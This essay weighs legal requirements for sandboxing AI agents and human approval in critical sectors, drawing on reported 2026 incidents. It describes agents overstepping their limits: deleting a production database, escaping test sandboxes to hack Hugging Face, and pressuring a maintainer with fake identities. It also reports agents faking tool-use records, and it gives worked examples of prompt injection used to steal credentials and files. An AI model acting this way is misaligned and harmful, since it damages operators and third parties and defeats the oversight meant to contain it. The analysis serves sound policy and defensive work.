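# Requiring sandboxes for AI agents and human decisions in critical sectors

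## AI agents, the incidents of 2026 and the two proposals

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks using tools, files, accounts or networks. Because an agent acts, its mistakes can have real effects, and two rules to contain them often appear together in policy debates. One would require agents to run inside a sandbox, a technically isolated environment that limits what they can read, change, run or contact. The other would require a person to approve certain actions in advance, an arrangement called a human in the loop. It would apply in critical sectors, fields such as energy, water, health, finance and defence whose failure would endanger lives or essential services.

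The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes both safeguards but does not recommend that governments require either. The pressure to require them comes from elsewhere, much of it from what agents did between April and August 2026.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model that produces text. Some of that text requests actions, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. The software around the model, called the harness, connects it to tools and determines which actions it can take. The harness passes each request to a tool and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the task ends. The tools might include a web browser, a program that runs code or a link to a cloud service. Many services require users to prove who they are, so agents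 often hold credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens. An agent's authority is the sum of its permissions: its credentials, its network access, the data it can open and its power to run code or spend money. Two agents with the same model can pose quite different risks if one has more authority.

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person reads it before anything happens. The person may believe it and come to harm, but someone has a chance to notice the error. An agent can act on a wrong guess directly in a live system. Long tasks make this worse, because models become less reliable when projects involve many steps, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of findings by Bengio and colleagues. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, makes independent errors and never corrects itself will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100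 ≈ 0.37). Real agents do catch some of their own errors, so this figure is only illustrative.

Language models also seem to respond differently to harmful requests when they work as agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which they were often more likely to comply than when they worked as chatbots.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or code file, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Bengio and colleagues reproduce developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, in which the success rate of these attacks falls but is still relatively high when the attacker gets ten attempts.

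### Failures in everyday use

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one those firms depended on. The agent's model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its harness was Cursor, a popular coding product. Its tool was a connection to Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, and its credential was a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which draws on a post by the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it hit a credential problem. It deleted a storage volume in nine seconds to fix the problem, but the volume held the live database.

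*An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, during which rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings. Some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect a car. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane at first thought three months of reservations were permanently lost, because the newest backup he could recover was that old. Railway then restored the data from its own disaster backups, so the lasting damage was far smaller than the early headlines implied.

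Railway's account of the cause is more useful than the agent's much-quoted written apology, which is weak evidence because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token gave access to the customer's whole account, the widest level the company offers, although narrower ones existed. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The same request through the programming interface, which software uses, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

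Crane had also written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but they did not stop the deletion. This is probably the most important fact in the case for anyone drafting a rule. A written instruction only influences what the model does, whereas a token limited to the staging environment does not work on anything else. Abdelwahab adds that an agent's errors differ from an engineer's. Engineers know why they are typing a command, but an agent acts on an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Engineers who realise they have made a mistake also tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and sometimes make things worse. Railway has an obvious interest in distancing itself from the agent, but it also concedes the faults in its own design.

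The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, recounts a smaller case reported by ABC News (ASD, 2026). A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The stakes were trivial, but the customer who was removed had never agreed to deal with an agent.

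It is hard to say how common such failures are. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent. That figure counts firms, so a firm that had a minor data leak counts the same as one that had a database wiped.

### The July incidents in testing

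Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

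*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's fullest public summary. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking skill, under reduced safeguards, when they got past controls that should have kept them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. OpenAI quarantined the internal model that had done most of the damage, which was never intended for release, and delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

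The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while looking for answers to ExploitGym, a benchmark whose tasks require an agent to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is somewhat reassuring about motive, but it also means that a regulator cannot rely on companies to prevent such attacks by screening agents for malice.

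In its recorded reasoning, one agent described what it was doing to Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Another paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. With a human in the loop, a person would decide at such a pause whether the agent could go ahead.

OpenAI was slow to see what was happening. It says that one of its teams noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how significant the agents' communications were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the full extent of the breach came on 19 July, three days after the victim disclosed it publicly.

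The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

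The agents in AISI's tests never broke out of their sandbox. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The tests would have complied with a rule that required only a sandbox. A person reviewing the malicious code stopped it, but this is weaker evidence for human approval than it may seem, because the reviewer had no connection to the test and nobody had appointed them to oversee anything. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

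According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had hacked companies after being given internet access by mistake during tests, and the reports led to calls for regulation.

All of the July incidents happened in testing, and the test conditions limit what anyone can infer from them. Safeguards were down and the tasks were very hard. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The incidents show that current agents can do these things, but give little evidence of how often they would do them in an office. The PocketOS and gym incidents, by contrast, happened in ordinary use and involved little or no hacking skill. In both,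 the agent had too much permission and no way to undo what it had done.

None of these incidents struck a power grid, a hospital or a bank. The case for human decisions in critical sectors therefore involves assuming that agents with similar authority over more important systems would fail in similar ways. This is plausible because utilities and hospitals can buy the same models and harnesses as a car rental supplier.

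### The two proposals

Bengio and colleagues discuss the two safeguards one after the other, among the measures companies can apply once a model is in use. They write that deployers can design systems to work with people instead of fully autonomously. They consider this important where wrong decisions can do significant harm, such as in finance, healthcare and policing. But they add that a human in the loop is "often impractical". Sometimes decisions come too quickly, as in chat applications with millions of users. In other cases, human bias and error compound the risk. People also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

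They say that sandboxing limits the ways an agent can directly influence the world, which makes the agent much easier to oversee. An agent that cannot post to the internet or edit a computer's files cannot do unexpected harm by those routes. They also caution that sandboxing cannot always be used where a system must act directly in the world.

Sandboxes and human approval can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Sandboxes help least when the agent's job is to change something real, which is also when one would most want a person to decide. Tight technical limits are most desirable when decisions are fast and numerous, since human approval helps least there. The pairing offers much less when an agent has to act on the real world faster than a person can follow, as in automated trading.

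Others emphasise technical measures more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats sandboxing as necessary for further progress in agent safety, along with ways to identify agents and better tests of their behaviour. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with more isolated sandboxes, tighter internet restrictions and more automated monitoring, reasoning that safeguards must work as fast as the agents do.

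### What a government "requirement" can be

Guidance is the weakest form because nobody is fined for ignoring an agency's advice, although a court or an insurer may later treat it as the standard a careful operator should have met. ASD recommends that individuals limit agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and keep a human in the loop, so something close to both proposals already exists in Australia as advice. In the United States, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper in February on identity and authorisation for agents. David Soto, the security chief of Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting", and he wants clarification of how existing regulations apply when an agent does the work.

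Under a public procurement condition, a ministry can refuse to buy any agent that runs outside a sandbox, and a supplier that breaks the condition can lose its contract. The condition does not apply to firms that sell nothing to the government. AISI encourages private organisations to use their buying power in a similar way by requiring Cyber Essentials, a British security certification, across their supply chains.

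A licence condition binds a business that needs official permission to operate, such as a bank or a nuclear plant. The regulator writes the rule into the licence, checks compliance and can withdraw the licence as a last resort. This suits the proposal for human decisions fairly well, because many operators in critical sectors already answer to a licensing body. Licence conditions are a poor fit for a general sandbox rule, because a firm like PocketOS does not need that kind of licence to sell booking software.

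A statute with penalties can apply to everyone it names, with or without a licence, but a legislature needs time to pass it. Some legislators worry about the delay. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois, who had each written an AI safety law, asked the leading companies to negotiate an independently verified safety pact. The lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and they said that the pact should not replace legislation. Such a pact would not be a government requirement in any of these senses, since a company that abandoned it would break a promise without breaking the law.

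## What a sandbox restricts and how it differs from a regulatory sandbox

A sandbox rule in any legal form would need a definition that an inspector could check. The most practical definition specifies the limits a sandbox places on an agent's files, network connections, credentials, ability to run code, computing resources and spending. Software outside the model enforces most of these limits, usually the operating system or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. When the agent requests something beyond a limit, the request fails.

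### What each limit prevents

File limits confine an agent to particular folders. According to *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's post about its coding agent, Claude Code, this matters most after a successful prompt injection, because the agent still cannot alter sensitive system files. The limits can also restrict what an agent does within a folder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three settings for a folder shared with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. Even when deletion is blocked, an agent that can write to a file can often overwrite its contents.

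Network limits determine which outside computers the agent can contact. The usual design blocks every connection except those on a short list. This stops an agent from sending private data to a stranger, downloading malicious code or attacking another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

A sandbox limits credentials because an agent cannot leak or misuse a key it never had. Claude Cowork keeps the user's passwords and keys outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions that lasts for one session and can be cancelled without affecting the user's own access. At PocketOS, by contrast, the agent could access a file containing a token for the whole cloud account.

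An agent that can run code can do almost anything its computer can do, so a sandbox restricts which programs it starts and where they run. When Claude runs code for a claude.ai user, the code runs on Anthropic's servers, in a compartment whose files disappear when the session ends. A destructive command there cannot affect the user's computer, and malicious software cannot remain for the next session.

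Caps on processor time, memory and storage stop a faulty loop from running for days or crowding out other programs. They also make it harder for an agent to start many copies of itself. Spending caps prevent unwanted purchases and runaway cloud bills. The bank or cloud provider that takes the money generally has to enforce these caps, because a network filter treats an order for one server the same as an order for a thousand.

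A sandbox can also cover only part of what an agent does. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the commands that the agent runs on the command line. According to Anthropic's documentation, it doesn't cover other parts of a session, including the agent's built-in tools, its connectors to other services and scripts that run automatically. Restricting those requires a sandbox around the whole program. A company could truthfully claim that its agent "uses a sandbox" while leaving all of these uncovered, so a legal definition would have to specify what the sandbox must cover.

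### Why an instruction is not a sandbox

Training and instructions, such as PocketOS's safety rules, affect how likely a model is to do something, whereas a sandbox limits what it can do. Even a model that resists prompt injection well is more likely to fail when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

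In a February 2026 test by Anthropic staff, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code that looked like a routine task. One step was to read the file containing the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that a human contractor would have done the same, because the instructions came from the legitimate user and looked normal. A network limit would have blocked the upload however the model interpreted the request, and a file limit would have kept the agent from reading the credentials.

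A sandbox can still fail, because all software has flaws. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. It found that widely used isolation components held up, while the parts it had built itself failed. This is only one company's experience, but the account is more credible because it reflects badly on the company, and it gives regulators a reason to favour standard components.

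Some sandboxes also have an override. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead that program to run a command without the limits. The easier it is to grant such exceptions, the less the sandbox differs from an instruction to the agent.

### A coding agent repairing billing software

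Suppose a company's billing software charges some customers twice, and the company asks a coding agent to fix it. An engineer first makes a disposable copy of the code and a test database of invented customers. The agent can change the code but can only read the tax tables. It can contact only two websites, one with documentation and one that supplies standard software packages. It has a token for the payment company's test service, where no real money moves, that expires after four hours. The engineer also caps the computing time and gives the agent no way to pay for anything.

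The agent finds the fault, edits the code and runs the tests. If it wipes the database, the engineer makes another copy. If a package contains hidden instructions to send the company's customer list to an attacker, the agent has neither the list nor a connection to the attacker's server.

When the agent finishes, its changes are still inside the sandbox. An engineer reads them, and a separate system then installs the approved version in the live billing system, using credentials the agent never has. This arrangement would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but it would not catch every mistake. If the agent's repair undercharges customers in some rare case and the engineer misses it, the error will reach real bills.

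### Hard cases

An agent that sends email could do harm through the same channel it needs for its job. A sandbox can restrict the agent to known recipients, limit how many messages it sends or let it write only drafts. But the sandbox cannot stop it from sending a false statement to a customer it has permission to contact.

Anthropic learned of a related problem in Claude Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. In an attack that an outside party reported, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because its destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now treats each entry on that list as permission to use everything the site offers, and its filter rejects any request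 that lacks the session's own token. A sound definition of a sandbox would therefore cover both which destinations an agent can reach and what it can do there.

An agent that browses the open web cannot be restricted to a short list of sites. Even reading a page can leak information, since the agent can put private data into the address it requests. Network limits therefore offer little protection, and the sandbox has to rely more on file and credential limits. An operator can keep private files and passwords out of the browsing environment, or have one agent read the untrusted pages and pass only structured facts, such as a price or a date, to the agent that has access to private data.

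That division of labour is safe only if the agents do not trust each other too much. Anthropic warns that if the main agent treats another agent's report as more reliable than a web page, an attacker can use the report to insert instructions. A poisoned file left by one agent in a shared workspace can influence all the others, and if it is stored in lasting memory, it loads again each time an agent starts. If one agent can read medical records and another can reach the internet, a folder they share connects the records to the internet. The definition therefore has to cover the group's combined permissions, even if each agent has its own sandbox.

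The hardest case for the definition is output that trusted software later executes. A file that is harmless text inside the sandbox can become a working program once it leaves. Outside researchers found a version of this problem in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. An attacker could put a settings file containing a command into a code project. When a developer opened the project, Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by leaving such files unread until the user had agreed. In the billing example, the equivalent danger is that the agent edits an installation script, which the company's release system then runs with full access to the live database. The agent's code would then be running outside the sandbox, even though every limit on the agent had held. A rule that covers only what happens inside the sandbox would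 miss this, so the definition should include the review at the exit.

### Sandboxes for testing and for everyday use

Developers use testing sandboxes to find out what a model can do, often by provoking dangerous behaviour with safeguards switched off. Very little besides measurements needs to leave such a sandbox, so its operator can make it very restrictive. A sandbox for everyday use contains a product with its safeguards on, but it has to let useful work out. It also holds a customer's real files, so an agent can do serious damage without leaving it.

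The July incidents involved testing sandboxes. OpenAI's boundary failed, AISI left internet access open on purpose, and Anthropic left it open by accident. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces Anthropic's mistake to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. A rule requiring a sandbox around deployed products would not have applied to any of these tests, and a rule limited to testing would not have helped PocketOS.

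Isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for security. Corporate customers asked Anthropic why their monitoring software could not observe activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, and the reason was that the isolation containing the agent also blocked the software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring. A bank with a legal duty to monitor its computers might struggle to meet both that duty and a strict sandbox rule.

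### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a legal programme and need not involve technical isolation. Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes regulatory sandboxes as government-run programmes in which firms offer new products under close supervision for a limited period, often with guidance, faster registration or waivers of particular rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first for financial technology in 2016. By November 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 regulatory sandboxes, some only announced, across 57 jurisdictions.

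Supporters of regulatory sandboxes argue that regulators write better rules after watching a technology in use. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) supports AI sandboxes for this reason and treats regulatory learning, more than growth, as their core purpose. Nabil works for the group's affiliated foundation, so the two sources are not independent. The best-known evidence is a study of the British scheme, which found that participating firms raised significantly more capital than comparable firms outside it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. This suggests that investors value a regulator's attention, but it provides little evidence on whether the products became safer or the rules better.

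The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to set up an AI regulatory sandbox. A company agrees a plan with the national authority, then develops and tests its system for a limited time before putting it on the market, sometimes in real-world conditions. If it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines for breaking the Act during that time, but it remains liable for damage to other people. Supporters value the annual reports that authorities must send to the EU's AI Office, while critics doubt that small firms have the legal staff to take part. Only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, so there is little experience to test either view. That month, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to move the deadline for setting up the sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027.

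American proposals go further in relaxing rules. Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to create regulatory sandboxes with a lighter compliance burden. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had already introduced a detailed bill, the *SANDBOX Act* (2025), in the U.S. Senate the previous September. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act* page. Cruz argues that the bill would give entrepreneurs room to build and compete within limits that protect safety, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

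Under the bill, a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal agency rules for an AI product. The agency responsible for each rule would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the agency did not reply, the Office's director would presume it had no objection. If it refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve the waiver anyway. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed four times, for a total of ten years. Companies would have to sign an agreement on how they would reduce the risks, and would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. Consumers would keep their right to sue.

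The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report from a left-leaning think tank, argues that the bill uses innovation as cover for an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects specifically to the director's power to overrule agencies and to what it calls automatic waivers. No waiver would take effect without a signed agreement, so "automatic" is a little strong, but the bill's text largely supports the wider criticism. The director could seek waivers on the Office's own initiative, and any company could then apply to use them, which looks more like changing a rule than running an experiment. The bill's four stated purposes all concern developing AI, jobs and economic opportunity. It provides for learning mainly through a yearly list of rules that the director thinks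 Congress should repeal or amend.

The bill also fits poorly with the kind of harm that agents have caused so far, because it defines a risk of economic damage as likely "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A business's deleted booking database might well not qualify. The programme's general terms also do not require a participant's software to run in isolation, although an individual agreement could.

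A law about technical sandboxes would normally add a duty, whereas a law about regulatory sandboxes often suspends a duty or a penalty. The two can conflict: if a federal agency required AI agents to run inside technical sandboxes, or required a person to approve their actions, a company could ask to have that rule waived under the SANDBOX Act. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes rules that business groups want relaxed, and one group complains that transport regulations often assume a human is operating the vehicle. A requirement that Congress wrote into a statute would be safer from waiver, because the bill covers only agency rules and guidance. A regulator could also combine the two kinds of sandbox by admitting a company to its programme only if the company's agents run in technical isolation.

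## The argument for requiring sandboxes by law

A clear definition of a sandbox does not by itself give a government a reason to force anyone to use one. The case for compulsion has four premises:

1. AI agents sometimes act outside their instructions, and training does not yet reliably prevent this.
2. Isolation reduces the harm an agent can do, whatever made it misbehave.
3. Operators spend too little on isolation, because other people bear part of the damage.
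4. A regulator can specify what isolation must achieve and check that an operator has achieved it.

The argument depends on all four premises. If training worked reliably, agents would need much less isolation, and if operators already paid for enough isolation, a law would mostly add paperwork. Different people defend different premises, and each premise faces a serious objection.

### Misbehaviour that training does not prevent

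The July incidents are the best-known cases of agents exceeding their instructions, but there are others. According to the technology news site ITWeb, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, cyber intrusions and interference with shutdown controls. The true total is probably much higher, since OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

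Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, defends this premise in a newspaper article quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. He writes that today's AIs "appear to occasionally lie or cheat, even when they know better". The research groups METR and Redwood Research found similar behavior when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, agents had successfully faked records of their tool use in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, although the reviewers described the faking as small-scale.

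Someone could accept all of this and still prefer to fix the agents rather than require sandboxes. The legal article *Law-Following AI* proposes that the law should impose duties on AI agents about as broad as those it imposes on people, and should require developers to design agents that rigorously obey those duties. An agent that reliably refused to break the law would not have hacked Hugging Face, even without a sandbox. This approach would also help with agents that need wide access to do their jobs, where a sandbox helps least.

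But nobody can yet demonstrate that an agent has this property. The agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned scope. Good behaviour in one setting also does not guarantee good behaviour in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to have Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

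Even a very low failure rate matters when agents do enough work. If an agent seriously exceeds its instructions in one task out of 100,000, a company whose agents complete a million tasks a day should expect ten such failures a day. Many harmful mistakes also break no law, so a law-abiding agent could still wipe its operator's database. Developers can improve training and isolate agents at the same time, and the case for isolation will weaken if they learn to prove that training has worked.

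### Isolation works whatever the cause

An agent may do harm because it misread its task, followed hidden instructions in a web page, pursued a high test score or had a malicious user. A sandbox can limit the damage in each case. A $200 spending cap on the vending machine would have limited its losses whether the agent was confused or the journalists had tricked it.

Isolation also has an advantage over measures that take effect after something goes wrong, because limiting what an agent can reach does not depend on anyone noticing the problem in time. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an emergency shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which does not exist for some actions.

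The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group often wary of technology regulation, supports this premise. In the group's *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) write that longstanding practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or mitigated the Hugging Face incident.

The obvious objection to requiring sandboxes is that OpenAI used one and its agents got out. About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If one of the world's best-funded AI companies cannot contain its agents, a hospital's IT department seems unlikely to do better. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that making any networked environment truly secure is essentially impossible.

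Defenders of sandboxes reply that an operator should use several barriers, so that the others still hold when one fails. Suppose an agent has to get past three barriers to reach an outside system, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In practice they are rarely independent. If there is also a 2% chance that a single mistake, such as a wrong setting, disables all three, the overall chance of failure rises to about 2.1%, roughly 21 times as high. Adding barriers therefore helps most when they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Three filters that one administrator configures from the same screen may offer little more protection than one.

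Layers can also reduce the damage after an escape. An agent that reaches the internet without credentials can do less than one with an administrator's password, and a working alarm shortens the time it has to act. After the breach, OpenAI tightened both its isolation and its monitoring.

EFF may overstate how easily better practice would have prevented the breach. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, write that such incidents probably would not have occurred if companies had followed basic security protocols. But Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) describes an escape through a previously unknown software flaw, which no operator could have patched in advance. EFF's criticism is much stronger on detection, because the letter also describes an intrusion that OpenAI did not notice for a week. Basic monitoring should have made the escape much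 shorter, even if it might not have prevented it.

### Whether a tight sandbox leaves a useful agent

An agent needs some access to other systems to be useful, but that access also creates risk. *Sandboxing AI Agents*, by the software company Octopus Deploy, distinguishes local agents from shared ones. A local agent works on one person's computer and may do almost anything for them, from writing code to sorting email, so it tends to have broad access to files, commands and networks. Octopus Deploy recommends sandboxes for local agents because this access makes them dangerous. A shared agent does one specialised job for many people. Octopus Deploy thinks the word "sandbox" means little for shared agents, because their tools are ordinary web services that a company can protect with its existing security practices.

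A law could match its limits to the task. Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, proposes in Common Dreams that safeguards should increase with an agent's authority. An assistant that summarises memos would face light rules. An agent that can log in to live systems, run code, make purchases or change infrastructure would need an isolated environment, limited credentials, strict logging and several other controls. He says that in his experience strong safeguards increase trust and speed up adoption, though he offers no data. A sandbox can also save users some work, since an agent inside one needs to ask for approval less often.

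This reply works well for access that the task does not require. A coding agent rarely needs the payroll database, and removing that access would hardly affect its work. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The reply is weaker for access that the task does require, since an agent that can run payroll can also pay the wrong people. There, a sandbox law would have to rely on transaction limits, human approval, or delays that give a person time to reverse an action.

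### The externality argument

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Pollution is the textbook example. A factory that does not pay for the harm its pollution causes will pollute too much. Insecure AI agents may create the same problem.

Suppose isolation costs a company $40,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of expected damage. If the company would bear all the damage, it has good reason to pay. If outsiders would bear 70% of it, the company would spend $40,000 to save only $30,000, so it would do better not to pay, even though the company and outsiders together would lose $60,000 a year. In general, a company underinvests when isolation costs less than the total harm it prevents but more than the company's own share of that harm.

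Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues defend this premise, writing that new legislation should stop AI companies from taking "unreasonable risks with the public's security". The July intrusions are strong examples because the victims had no part in the tests. McKinney and Python report that the breaches affected numerous third-party websites, including those of Hugging Face and the Australian healthcare system. Public Citizen reports that they also affected a customer account at Modal Labs, another technology company. Truthout reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Mother Jones that the risks will remain without interventions that "actually change the incentives that companies face".

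One could reply that companies already suffer serious consequences from these failures. OpenAI delayed training, faced investigations and received much bad publicity. Agents often harm their own operators too, as happened to PocketOS. Companies are also starting to offer safeguards. According to ITWeb, the chip maker Nvidia has launched a platform that monitors agents from outside and stops them when they exceed their limits.

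These costs reduce the externality but do not remove it. Bad publicity depends on someone discovering who was responsible, and a small, unknown operator has little reputation to lose. When PocketOS lost its data, people waiting to collect cars also suffered, though they had chosen neither the agent nor the cloud provider. Still, the objection suggests that a legal duty is most justified where operators have the least reason to act on their own. An operator has good reasons to protect its files from deletion but weaker reasons to prevent its agent from attacking a stranger, so the case for requiring network and credential limits is stronger than the case for requiring limits that mainly protect the operator.

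Some underinvestment may also come from ignorance. The research firm Gartner predicts, according to ITWeb, that by 2029 at least 70% of organisations using agents in live operations will have a significant service, security or cost incident, partly because of inadequate controls. Gartner sells advice on managing these risks, so the forecast deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, many of these organisations will harm themselves, which the externality argument does not explain. Free guidance might be enough for companies that do not understand the danger, but it would do little for those that understand it and expect the losses to fall on others.

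### Whether a regulator can specify and check it

Tsipursky defends this premise most clearly. In Common Dreams, he argues that rules based on a model's intelligence would lead to years of debate over definitions, whereas authority is easier to observe because a system "either can or cannot reach a protected database". Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds also seem to think the government can test containment. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that they want mandatory federal standards and independent testing, and that in their letter they call for more rigorous tests of whether models can evade a sandbox. *China's Answer to AI Safety* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that China is already developing safety standards for agents.

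Tsipursky is right that an agent either can or cannot reach a database, but finding out which is often hard. OpenAI believed its agents could not reach the internet. An agent with no direct connection to a database may still reach it through another service that has one. An inspector can quickly confirm that a listed connection is blocked, but confirming that no other route exists takes skilled testers and much more time.

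Few governments have such testers in large numbers. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that governing agents well takes technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments currently struggle to provide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposed rules for advanced AI for depending on measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions that mostly do not exist yet. Sandbox rules would depend less on these than rules about how dangerous a model is, because security firms already test whether outsiders can break into a network, and some of the same skills apply to testing whether an agent can break out. But there could easily be more agents than these firms can handle.

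#### A rule that ages

Technical rules also go out of date. A statute that named a particular kind of virtual machine in 2026 might require an obsolete product in 2030, and companies would have to keep paying for it. Models are getting better at finding software flaws, so next year's agents may escape a barrier that contains today's.

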